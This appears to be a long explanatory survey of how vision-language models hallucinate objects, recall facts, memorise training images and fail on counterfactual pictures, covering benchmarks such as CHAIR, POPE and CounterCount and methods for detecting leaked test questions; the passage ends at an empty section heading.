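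Researchers tested captioning systems on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions and outlines of 80 types of object. They counted an object as present if it appeared in either the outlines or the human captions. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the generated captions mentioned an object that was not there. A dining table was the most common invented object for all but one system, often after words such as "sitting", and invented sinks often followed the word "kitchen".

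To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted each word from the preceding words alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the text-only model ranked "fork" as the most likely last word, although the image-only model's top predictions did not include a fork. The researchers then removed parts of one captioning system step by step. The versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's predictions, as one would expect if the system was filling gaps in the visual information with familiar wording.

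CHAIR counts only false additions. If a system added a cabinet to every kitchen, such a measure would penalise it only in the 4% of kitchens that had none. CHAIR scores also depend on how much a model writes and how the request is worded. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CHAIRᵢ of LLaVA, an early open VLM, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption".

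The researchers proposed a test called POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. The researchers chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the MSCOCO image collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. They had found that about half of the objects vision-language models invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, so they expected questions about common or frequently co-occurring objects to be harder than questions about random ones.

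The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, fell from 88.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random to 81.4% when they were common objects and 74.4% when they were objects that usually accompany those in the picture. In all three versions, it recognised about 93–94% of the objects that were present, so nearly all the loss came from absent objects. From these figures, we can calculate that it wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the common ones and 45% of the usual companions. Three of the other models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions, so their near-perfect record on objects that were present is little evidence that they perceived them.

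Later models score far higher on POPE, but the test has two weaknesses. Its answer key comes from MSCOCO's annotations, and *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting errors in them noticeably changed the ranking of models. The objects present also tend to be typical of their scenes, so a model can correctly answer "yes" when asked whether an image of a baseball field contains a bat, without finding the bat.

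*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested this second weakness by changing the objects asked about in 50 POPE questions while keeping the same pictures. Where the answer was "yes", the new object was present but unexpected, such as a large vehicle on a baseball field. Where the answer was "no", it was plausible but absent, such as a sheep in a rural scene with a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 100 to 61, where random answers would score about 50. Three open models fell from 96 or above to about 58. Because the test used only 50 questions, chosen by hand to be difficult, it is better evidence that such failures exist than of how common they are.

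Their larger benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and GPT-5 scored 78.6 on it. GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported 11% of the plausible but absent ones, so its expectations apparently led it to overlook objects more often than to invent them. The selection method may have exaggerated this difference, because the researchers chose the unexpected objects by giving GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in each picture and keeping smaller ones that it judged unlikely to be there. The unexpected objects therefore went against GPT-5's own expectations and were relatively hard to see. Size does not seem to explain the whole difference, because even among large objects, GPT-5 found 94% in POPE and 84% in the new benchmark.

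None of these tests directly counts the details a model adds that happen to be true. Vo notes that no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard and that researchers still report CHAIR and POPE together.

### Recognising something and recalling the rest

A model can reasonably guess that any kitchen has a sink, but some pictures let it draw on much more specific knowledge. If it can identify Stonehenge from a few stones and their arrangement, its description may then include anything it has learned about Stonehenge from text.

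Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, measured how well models recall facts about things shown in images. They collected pictures of landmarks, dishes and everyday things, and wrote two versions of general-knowledge questions about each. In the text condition, the question named the thing and came with an uninformative picture, such as random pixels. In the image condition, the question referred only to the image, and the model received the real picture.

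The researchers filtered the questions separately for each of seven models. They kept a question only if the model could name the thing in the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped a question if the model could answer it without the name and with an uninformative picture, since that meant it could guess. The remaining questions were therefore about things the model could recognise and facts it had stored.

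The models answered 84.7% of these questions correctly when given the name and 42.1% when given the picture. The gap was widest in a separate set of handwritten digits, where a typical question asked for the digit in the image plus 17. The models were right 98.7% of the time when the digit was written in the question and 31.3% when it appeared only in the picture, even though they had already identified the same digit correctly. Evidently, a model can recognize what is in an image without being able to use everything it associates with that thing's name.

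These were older models, up to GPT-4V, and the researchers told them to answer directly. A model that reasons in writing can first write "this is Stonehenge" and then use the name as text. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, studied four such models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark that asks for facts about people, places and things identified only by a picture.

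On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from misidentifying the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that in roughly 65% of all errors, the model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it because it had misidentified the picture. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, where models recognized the picture correctly but still failed. Writing the name down before answering may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and questions, and neither tested that explanation directly.

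Min and colleagues then looked at what leads a model to recognize an image. One example is a painting of two bearded men in a dim room. In one written chain of reasoning, the model described their robes and postures and concluded that they were two doctors. In another, it mentioned two keys beside the seated man, connected them with Saint Peter, and correctly identified the painting as Saints Peter and Paul.

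The researchers tested such clues on questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They took a failed attempt, stopped it just before the model named its first wrong candidate, inserted either a distinctive clue or a general description of the picture, and let the model continue. Compared with inserting nothing, the clue raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 percentage points and the description raised it by 2.1. When inserted after the wrong name, the clue still added 7.2 points, but the description made no useful difference.

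Some of the clue's advantage comes from how the researchers selected clues. They used only clues from which another model, GPT-6 Luna, could name the thing without the image, and they did not apply this filter to the general descriptions. But the filter also shows that a correct identification may need very little visual information. If a sentence about two keys is enough to name the painting, the model can identify the rest of the scene without examining it.

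### A poster of the Mona Lisa

Suppose someone photographs a Mona Lisa poster on a kitchen wall and a VLM produces this description:

"This is the Mona Lisa, which Leonardo da Vinci painted in oil on a poplar panel. It hangs in the Louvre. The woman rests her right hand on her left wrist, with a winding road behind her. This copy is a poster, held to a tiled wall with green tape. Its lower left corner is missing, and someone has written 'milk, Tuesday' in the margin."

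Assume that every claim is true and that the photograph was not in the training data.

| Claim | Could stored text supply it once the model has recognised the painting? | What this photograph had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| It is the Mona Lisa | No, this is the recognition itself | Enough of the face or pose to identify the painting |
| Leonardo painted it | Yes | Nothing further |
| It is in oil on poplar | Yes | Nothing further, and a poster could not show the wood |
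| The original hangs in the Louvre | Yes | Nothing further |
| Her right hand rests on her left wrist | Yes | Nothing further, though the hands may be visible |
| A winding road runs behind her | Yes | Nothing further, though the road may be visible |
| This copy is a poster | Partly, since a copy in a kitchen is probably a poster | Perhaps only the kitchen setting |
| Green tape holds it to a tiled wall | No, though tiles are common in kitchens | The tape and its colour |
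| The lower left corner is missing | No | The torn edge |
| Someone has written "milk, Tuesday" in the margin | No | The handwriting |

The claims about Leonardo, the poplar panel and the Louvre provide the least information about this photograph, though they may impress a reader most. The model did use the picture to identify the painting, but it can perceive which painting it is without perceiving the hands.

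The claims about the hands and the road are the hardest to attribute to either perception or memory, because both details are visible in the poster and well documented. Covering the lower part of the poster with a fruit bowl would help test the claim about the hands. If the model still described them, its description would be true of the painting but would have come from memory. The claims about the tape and the handwriting are much better evidence of perception, since knowledge of the Mona Lisa would not help the model describe either.

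### Filling in a photograph from its background

A model trained on a particular photograph may have stored details that nobody could infer from general knowledge. This is hard to show because a good inference can look just like a memory. If a model receives a patch of water from a photograph and says the photograph contains a bird, it may have stored that photograph, or it may only have learned that birds are common on water.

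Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, used a second model to separate memory of a particular training image from general knowledge of what tends to appear together. They studied image encoders that learn without labels. During training, such an encoder receives different crops of the same photograph and learns to give them similar vectors. A crop of water can therefore end up with a vector close to that of a crop showing the swan beside it, even though the water crop contains no part of the swan.

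The researchers divided ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, into three separate sets. They trained a target model on set A and an otherwise identical reference model on set B, and kept set X for comparison. For a photograph in A, they cut out the largest piece of background that avoided every marked object. They passed this piece through the target model and found the pictures in X whose vectors were most similar to its vector. If most of those pictures showed swans, they inferred that the missing object was a swan. They repeated the procedure with the reference model, which had not been trained on the photograph.

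If both models lead to the right answer, the background probably contains enough information to infer it. In one example, the crop includes a piece of concrete that often appears in pictures of dams, and both models retrieve dams. In another, the crop shows only water. The reference model retrieves things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the target model retrieves dams, apparently because it has linked that particular patch of water with the dam in the same training photograph.

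For an encoder trained with a method called VICReg, the target model's inferences were right nearly 95% of the time among the 1% of photographs on which the neighbours agreed most. Because these were the easiest cases, Meehan and colleagues also made a broader estimate. They counted the photographs whose object only the target model inferred correctly, and after 1,000 passes through the data these made up more than 15% of the training set. Some of these inferences would be lucky guesses, but the reference model should make lucky guesses about as often, and the photographs that only it got right made up less than 5%. The researchers therefore concluded that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense.

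The stored information could be more specific than the labels. The target model retrieved European badgers for photographs of European badgers and American badgers for photographs of American ones, using only backgrounds that showed no sign of a badger, although ImageNet puts both species in one category. The accuracy gap between the target and reference models grew with more training. On the 20% of photographs with the most confident inferences, it rose from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. Increasing the number of photographs from 100,000 to 500,000 hardly changed the gap.

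### Memory for images and their captions

The encoders in that experiment learned from images alone. Many VLMs instead use an encoder from CLIP, which learns from images with captions. Bordes and colleagues describe how CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture's vector is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. The original version learned from 400 million image-caption pairs.

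Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how strongly CLIP models memorise individual pairs. Their measure, CLIPMem, starts with an alignment score: the similarity between a picture and its caption, minus the average similarity of that picture to unrelated captions and of that caption to unrelated pictures. If model f trained on the pair and model g trained without it, then

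CLIPMem = alignment of the pair in f − alignment of the pair in g

A high score from f alone would prove little, because any competent model should match an ordinary picture of a dog with the caption "a dog". Subtracting g's score removes the part of f's score that doesn't depend on having trained on the pair. Training a new model for every pair would take too much compute, so the researchers replaced a whole group of pairs in g's training data with a different group.

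They also deliberately gave some pictures wrong or imprecise captions. These pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same model. The model cannot work out a wrong caption from the picture, so it can match the two only by storing the connection. The text encoder contributed more to this memorisation than the image encoder.

These findings apply to some extent to generative VLMs. If an encoder has linked a patch of water with a dam, the vector it passes to the language model may contain information about a dam even if the patch does not show one. The language model could then write "dam", and a researcher who looked only at the connection between the two parts would see the information arrive from the encoder and could wrongly conclude that it came from the pixels.

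These percentages do not carry over to VLMs. Meehan and colleagues took most of their measurements from a final part of the network that developers often remove before reusing an encoder, and memorisation was weaker in the layers before it. They also trained their encoders for up to 1,000 passes through the same photographs. Wang and colleagues used 100 passes through a small collection, while the usual setup for their software uses 32. A VLM that takes only CLIP's image encoder also doesn't include the text encoder, where more of the memorisation was. However, the VLM's language model can memorise captions too, and unlike CLIP it can write them out.

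The biggest practical obstacle to running the same comparison on a commercial VLM is the need for a reference model, trained in the same way but without the photograph. Outside researchers lack the training data and the money to make one. They can use another company's model as a rough substitute, but any difference in the results might then come from that model's design or general ability.

### Detecting leaked test questions

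Memory of particular items matters most in benchmarks, because a model that has memorized the test questions can score well without being good at the task. This is called contamination. Researchers usually lack a reference model to compare against, so they change the test and look for an unusual fall in accuracy.

In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) test for contamination with a method called MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, they reorder the options so that the right answer has a different letter. For captions, they translate the sentence from English to Chinese and back, remove important words from both versions, and ask the model to fill the gaps when given the picture. A model that fills the original correctly but fails on the paraphrase may have stored the original wording. They subtract the score before the change from the score after it, so a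 large negative number suggests contamination.

To test whether reordering the answer options reveals leaked test questions, the researchers trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on data that included 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark. These models scored about 70%, compared with 61.4% for a clean model. Reordering the options lowered the contaminated models' scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points and left the clean model's score almost unchanged. The method therefore detected the leak, but it removed only about a third of the nine-point advantage. The models had presumably learned the text of the right answers and could still find it under a different letter.

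Among twelve models available in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions. Song and colleagues also count the questions that a model gets right before the change and wrong after it, but that count is a poor measure of memory. LLaVA-1.5-7B switched from right to wrong on 10.5% of the ScienceQA test questions even though its accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Many of those switches must therefore reflect ordinary instability.

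A model may have stored the answer together with the picture, and changing the text leaves the picture as it was. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, therefore changed the picture. In one example, the question is about the speed limit on a road, and the sign shows 35. The researchers picked a different option, 45, as the new answer. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption of the scene to fit that answer, and an image generator produced a new picture from the caption and the outlines of the original. The road looks much the same, but the sign now reads 45. People then removed any question that the new picture did not clearly answer, which left 478 of 1,500 questions from the MMStar benchmark.

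The researchers tested clean models and versions they had deliberately trained on the benchmark. They also tried a stricter form of option reordering, in which a model must answer correctly under every rotation of the options. The table gives accuracy for some of these models. LoRA is a form of training that uses fewer computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Original questions | Right in every rotation | Altered pictures |
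|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 26.1% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, three passes through the test | 50.7% | 22.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 56.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one pass with LoRA | 78.4% | 55.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes through the test | 99.0% | 92.7% | 56.0% |

Rotating the answer options does not reliably reveal contamination. The most heavily contaminated Qwen model lost 6.3 points, nearly the same as the clean one. When the pictures were altered, both clean models improved and all the contaminated ones got worse. The clean models probably improved because the new pictures were made to show the answer plainly and people had removed the unclear ones.

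The results on the altered pictures also show that the contaminated models still used images. The right answer for each altered picture differed from the original answer, so a model that only repeated its stored answers would have scored zero. The contaminated Qwen model scored 56%. This was 22 points below its clean version, so training on the test had inflated its original score and also made it worse at answering from a new picture.

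Park and colleagues treat any overall fall in accuracy as a sign of contamination, which has the advantage of needing no clean model for comparison. The improvement in clean models makes this rule quite lenient, though. Suppose only a share c of the test had leaked, and Qwen behaved like the heavily contaminated version on those questions and like the clean one on the rest. Its overall score would change by

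16.2(1 − c) − 43.0c

This is zero when c is about 0.27, so a model that had memorised up to a quarter of the benchmark could pass the test. Researchers can also compare a model's answers to the original and altered versions of a single question, but one wrong answer to an altered picture may be an ordinary mistake. The clean Qwen model got about 22% of the altered questions wrong without having memorised any of them.

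## What does a model say when the image contradicts what it has learned?

Changing the number on a speed-limit sign can reveal that a model has memorized a test question. Researchers use the same method to check whether a model is answering from general knowledge. They create a counterfactual image by changing one well-known feature of a familiar subject, such as giving a dog five legs or making a strawberry blue, and then ask about that feature. A model that perceives the feature should give a different answer from one that relies on what it has learned.

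Wrong answers matter as well as right ones. A model that answers "four" about the five-legged dog may have recalled the usual number, while one that answers "six" or "two" has probably miscounted. But a model that misses one leg will also answer "four", so recall is the better explanation only if "four" comes up more often than it would from miscounting alone.

### Illusions without the trick

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, applied this idea to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Ullman made a counterpart in which the lines really are unequal, and removed the trick from nine other illusions in the same way. The counterpart of the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit was simply a duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models in the test, recognised the real illusions but also called most of the counterparts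 illusions. They even did so with some of the plain control pictures, included only to check that models could answer the questions.

Ullman argues that these failures also cast doubt on the models' answers about the real illusions, since a model may have only matched the picture to similar ones in its training data. Ten illusions are too few to show how common this is. Vo and colleagues later tested six illusions with many more pictures. GPT-4.1 answered 92% of the questions correctly for the original illusions and 5% for versions in which the true answer was reversed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 43% on the originals and 66% on the reversed versions, so not every model favored the textbook answer.

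### An extra leg

Vo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used the method mainly to test counting. They added a leg to 91 animals, altered the logos of car and shoe brands, added or removed a star or stripe on flags, removed or replaced a chess piece, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. They first tested five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on unaltered pictures, and all five named the subjects and gave the counts without a mistake.

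The models averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered pictures and gave the usual answer 75.7% of the time. They were right about 2% of the time for animal legs and for the rows and columns of game boards, 6% for logos, 9% for flags and 26% for chess pieces. Those five figures average 9%. The overall figure is higher because it also includes some grids that the researchers invented and the optical illusions. For the illusions, the models only had to answer yes or no, and about half of the pictures were unmodified.

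In the grids, every cell but one contains a number of dots or tally marks that fits a regular pattern. When asked about the cell that breaks the pattern, the models gave the right number 22% of the time and the number that would fit the pattern 43% of the time. The models could not have memorised these grids, so an expectation that overrides what is in one part of an image can also come from the rest of it.

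These edits usually changed a count by one, so some answers that gave the usual number could be miscounts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) included larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, and kept most counts small. Across 554 pairs of pictures, 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary versions and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so the usual number accounted for about 77% of the errors. The questions had four options, but guessing explains little of the accuracy, because the models still scored 46.8% without options.

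Missing parts caused more errors than extra ones. Models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed a part, such as one of a dog's legs, and 22–36% of the time when the researchers had added one.

Models scored 78% on altered flags in CounterCount, compared with 9% in the test by Vo and colleagues. The two tests used different models, but they also differed in how many items the models had to count. The American flag has 50 stars, and a model that can't reliably tell 49 from 50 has little basis for any answer except the usual number. Some of the apparent recall in the earlier test may therefore come from weak counting.

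### Newer models

GPT-5 averaged 30.72% on the pictures made by Vo and colleagues, compared with 20.25% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Most of GPT-5's advantage came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%, but it scored only 5% on animal legs.

Of the 16 models tested in CounterCount, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, from 2026, had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, scored 62.1%, and Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Ranking these models by their accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore be a poor way to predict which ones follow the image when it is unusual.

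Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for these results, so the scores may understate what the commercial models can do. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, but the researchers did not run this comparison on Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, so the results don't show how far the newest models have closed the gap.

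### What prompts the usual answer

Naming the subject in the question seems to make little difference to accuracy, which hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal". The picture of a parrot is apparently enough for a model to recall the usual number of wings. However, when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the image, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points to 12.56%.

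They also removed the backgrounds. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background encourages the usual answer by helping the model recognise the subject. But removing the background sometimes meant cropping the picture to the relevant part, which also makes that part easier to find.

Alzahrani and colleagues avoided this problem by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which kept those parts the same size and in the same place. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a model can still recognize the animal from a sharp leg or feather, and the study used different models and pictures. Still, the smaller gain suggests that hiding the context accounts for only part of the 21-point gain.

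### The blue strawberry

Models do much better with altered colours. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset that includes 575 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour. They collected photographs of objects on white backgrounds and asked a VLM what colours each object might be. They then changed the object's hue to one of the least likely common colours, keeping its texture and shading.

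When the researchers asked "What color is this strawberry?", three open models with about 7 billion parameters each answered correctly for 82–84% of the altered pictures. Their scores on the original pictures were only 0.4 to 4.2 points higher. Most errors were disagreements over similar hues, such as gold and orange, so even the wrong answers usually reflected the picture.

The researchers then showed the same altered pictures and asked what colour most strawberries are. The right answer is still "red", because the question is about strawberries in general. Accuracy fell from 84–87% when the picture showed the usual colour to 38–47% when it showed the altered one. The models often answered with the colour in the picture.

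Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues found the same effect in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which tested five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 of these colour pictures. When asked what colour the object is "here", the models were right at least 86% of the time, whether or not the colour was the usual one. When asked what colour the object "usually" is, they were right 92–96% of the time with an ordinary picture but 17.7–55.7% of the time with an altered one. Lietzow and colleagues traced answers from stored knowledge to a small set of attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

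In these results the image overrides what the model has learned, which is the reverse of the counting results. Recall can therefore be as hard to establish as perception. If a model is shown a red strawberry and correctly answers that strawberries are usually red, it may have taken the colour from the picture.

### Why counts and colours might differ

The colour studies used small open models, while the best-known counting results come from large commercial ones, so the difference in results could be due to the models. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. They used their test, PriVE-Bench, to ask the same eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about five kinds of altered feature.

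| Subject of the question | Eight-model average, ordinary | Eight-model average, altered | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an expected part is present | 84.2% | 52.8% | 97.1% | 57.7% |
| Number of parts or objects | 83.1% | 17.0% | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Logos and patterns on fashion items | 66.1% | 29.5% | 67.8% | 44.3% |
| Colours and other features of common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 72.6% | 85.1% |
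| Whether parts of a brain scan match | 53.4% | 34.6% | 60.8% | 31.5% |

The models were about as accurate at counting as at describing common objects in ordinary pictures, but in altered pictures they were far less accurate at counting. GPT-5 did better on altered common objects than on ordinary ones, while its counting accuracy fell by 78 points. The effect of altering a picture therefore depends on the kind of feature altered, even for the same model.

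These conditions were harsh because the prompts stated the usual fact before the question, and reasoning was off wherever possible. But they applied to every kind of feature, so they don't by themselves explain why the models did worst on counting.

One likely reason is that colours are easier to see. A strawberry's colour fills most of the object, so nearly every image vector that represents the strawberry carries some information about its colour. An extra leg takes up a small part of the picture, and the model has to separate it from the other legs and count them all. A similar contrast appears in questions about size. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked the three models which of two objects was bigger in pictures that contradicted what the models had learned, such as one of a fly drawn larger than a strawberry. The models were right 82–94% of the time.

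Making the relevant part of an image larger doesn't reliably improve counting. When Sun and colleagues added an enlarged view of that part, average counting accuracy fell by 3.1 points. When Vo and colleagues tripled the image's longest side, accuracy rose by only 2.85 points. If visibility is the problem, models probably have more trouble separating and adding up the parts than with the parts' size.

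The prior may also be weaker for colours. People paint, light and photograph objects in many colours, and unripe strawberries are green, but photographs of five-legged dogs are very rare. Suppose that, before using the picture, a model favours the usual answer over the unusual one by odds of r to 1, and that the visual evidence favours the unusual answer by a factor of L. The combined odds for the unusual answer are

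L / r

If the prior favours a dog having four legs by 1,000 to 1 and the visual evidence favours five by 50 to 1, the combined odds still favour four by 20 to 1. If the prior favours a red strawberry by 100 to 1 and the evidence favours blue by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds favour blue by 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong prior and weak visual evidence can produce the failures in counting. Following the prior isn't always a mistake. If the photograph were dark or blurred, "four" would be the best answer about the dog's legs.

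Evidence on whether larger models have stronger priors is mixed. In Vo and colleagues' test, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In CounterCount, larger models did better on altered pictures in every open family except Gemma-3. Lietzow and colleagues found that larger models were better at reporting an object's usual colour when the picture contradicted it. A stronger prior could explain this result, but so could following the question more closely.

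### What a failure shows about the ordinary picture

Suppose a model is asked how many legs the dog in an image has. It answers "four" for an ordinary dog, and "four" again after someone edits the image to add a fifth leg. The first answer is correct, but the model would have said "four" for a five-legged dog too, so its answer does not depend on the number of legs in the way that perception requires. This test covers only an added leg, though, and the model might still have answered differently about a three-legged dog.

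If the models in CounterCount were right about 91.6% of ordinary pictures and 49.5% of altered ones, they were right about both pictures in 41.1% (91.6 + 49.5 − 100) to 49.5% of pairs. So about half of their correct answers about ordinary pictures (46% to 55%) were paired with a wrong answer about the altered version.

The pixels may still have contributed to those correct answers. As in Lewis's Censor case, the dog's four legs might have caused the answer "four" even though the prior would have produced it anyway.

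Some evidence suggests that the correct count often does reach the model's internal activations. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from those activations, on pictures for which two Qwen models had given the usual number. At some intermediate layer, a probe strongly favoured the true count in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

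A model that answers correctly about an altered picture may still answer from memory about ordinary ones. It might recall "four" for most dogs and count the legs only when the picture looks unusual. On Lewis's account, that could still be seeing. A person who glances at a dog and says it has four legs may not have counted them, but would have noticed a fifth.

### Are the pictures fair?

Someone could object that the models fail because the pictures are strange or badly made. An image generator might draw an extra leg that looks like a shadow, or a model might reasonably treat the extra leg as a drawing error and report how many legs the animal normally has.

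Edited images sometimes fail to show the intended change, partly because image generators have priors too. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, had two people label each picture without knowing the intended answer, and kept only pictures for which both gave that answer and approved the quality. Without checks like these, some pictures might not match the answer key, which could make models look worse than they are.

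Alzahrani and colleagues checked their pictures by hand and showed them to people for a few seconds each. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, while each model answered alone. If each person were right only 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. These scores show that the pictures are clear enough for most people to agree on the right answer, but not that one person would score 97.5%. In the test by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of those pictures were hard for people too.

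Other results are hard to explain by poor image quality. Moondream-2B, a small model that can mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74% on the same animal pictures where the five large models averaged 2%. The extra legs must therefore be visible enough for a model to find most of them. Vo and colleagues also drew their flags and game boards with code, which avoids the flaws of image generators, and the large models still scored below 10% on both. Ullman's duck picture was ordinary too, so an unnatural image can't explain that result either.

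The wording of the question explains at most part of the failure. In the test by Vo and colleagues, telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their average accuracy by 1.87 points. If the errors had come mainly from ambiguity about whether the question was about the picture or the species, that instruction should have helped much more.

The pictures are unusual, so an accuracy of 49.5% on them does not show how often a model miscounts in ordinary use. But some real dogs have lost a leg, and CounterCount suggests that models are especially likely to give the usual number when a part is missing.

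### Helping a model follow the picture

Researchers have tried to reduce the influence of priors with instructions, warnings, examples and extra pictures. The table shows accuracy on altered pictures before and after several of these additions.

| Change | Models and source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only what is visible | Five models, Vo and colleagues | 17.1% | 18.9% |
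| Request to double-check | Five models, Vo and colleagues | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | Sixteen models, Alzahrani and colleagues | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary picture shown alongside | GPT-5, Sun and colleagues | 46.7% | 54.5% |
| Ordinary picture shown alongside | Gemma-3-12B, Sun and colleagues | 39.7% | 31.7% |
| Two examples of animals with leg counts | GPT-4.1, Vo and colleagues | 9.5% | 25.3% |
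| Two examples of animals with leg counts | o4-mini, Vo and colleagues | 0.2% | 1.8% |

In PriVE-Bench, showing both versions of a picture raised accuracy for all eight models except Gemma-3-12B. It helped with most kinds of feature but made it harder to judge whether an expected part was present. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary picture may sometimes strengthen the model's prior by showing what the object normally looks like.

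Examples in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues placed up to 32 pictures, with questions and correct answers, before the test picture. Where possible, they used altered pictures for half of the examples and balanced the answers evenly, so that the model could not gain by favouring one. The tasks covered counting, colour, shape, direction and position. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

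Wang and colleagues argue that the examples helped the models overcome their priors, since learning only the answer format should have improved accuracy equally on both kinds of picture. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, which weakens that comparison. In the more informative counting results, the larger model gained 29.4 points on altered pictures but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. We would expect this if the examples had made the model more likely to give unusual numbers in general, which would weaken the prior without making the model any better at counting.

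Examples also did not reliably help the models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no usual answer that could mislead them. Accuracy fell for some numbers.

The same limit appears in o4-mini's answers about animal legs. Vo and colleagues gave it two examples, told it that the leg counts in these examples had been verified, and hinted that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the animal's usual leg count fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8%, and nearly four in five answers gave some other wrong number. With the same examples and hint, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

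## How can tests measure how much an answer owes to the image?

A picture of a dog with an added leg tests one detail. Researchers also use coarser tests, in which they remove, degrade or replace the whole picture, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. But each of these changes does something besides removing information, and that side effect may explain the result.

| Test | A changed answer suggests | An unchanged answer suggests | What else could explain the result |
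|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | The answer depended on having an image | The question and the weights were enough | The model refuses, or guesses luckily |
| Blank or blur it | The answer depended on something now missing | The text or the remaining colours and shapes were enough | The input is unlike anything in training |
| Swap in another image | The answer depended on which image the model received | The model did not use what differs between the two | The model recognised the first image and recalled the rest, or the answer fits both |
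| Hide the relevant region | The answer depended on that region | Other cues were enough | The shape of the patch gives the object away, or the patch itself disturbs the model |
| Edit the relevant detail | The answer followed the detail, if it now matches the edit | The answer did not follow the detail | The edit left traces, failed, or changed something else as well |

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the original picture. The model may have counted the three stripes on a shoe even though it could have answered "three" without them, as in Lewis's censor case.

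### Withholding the image

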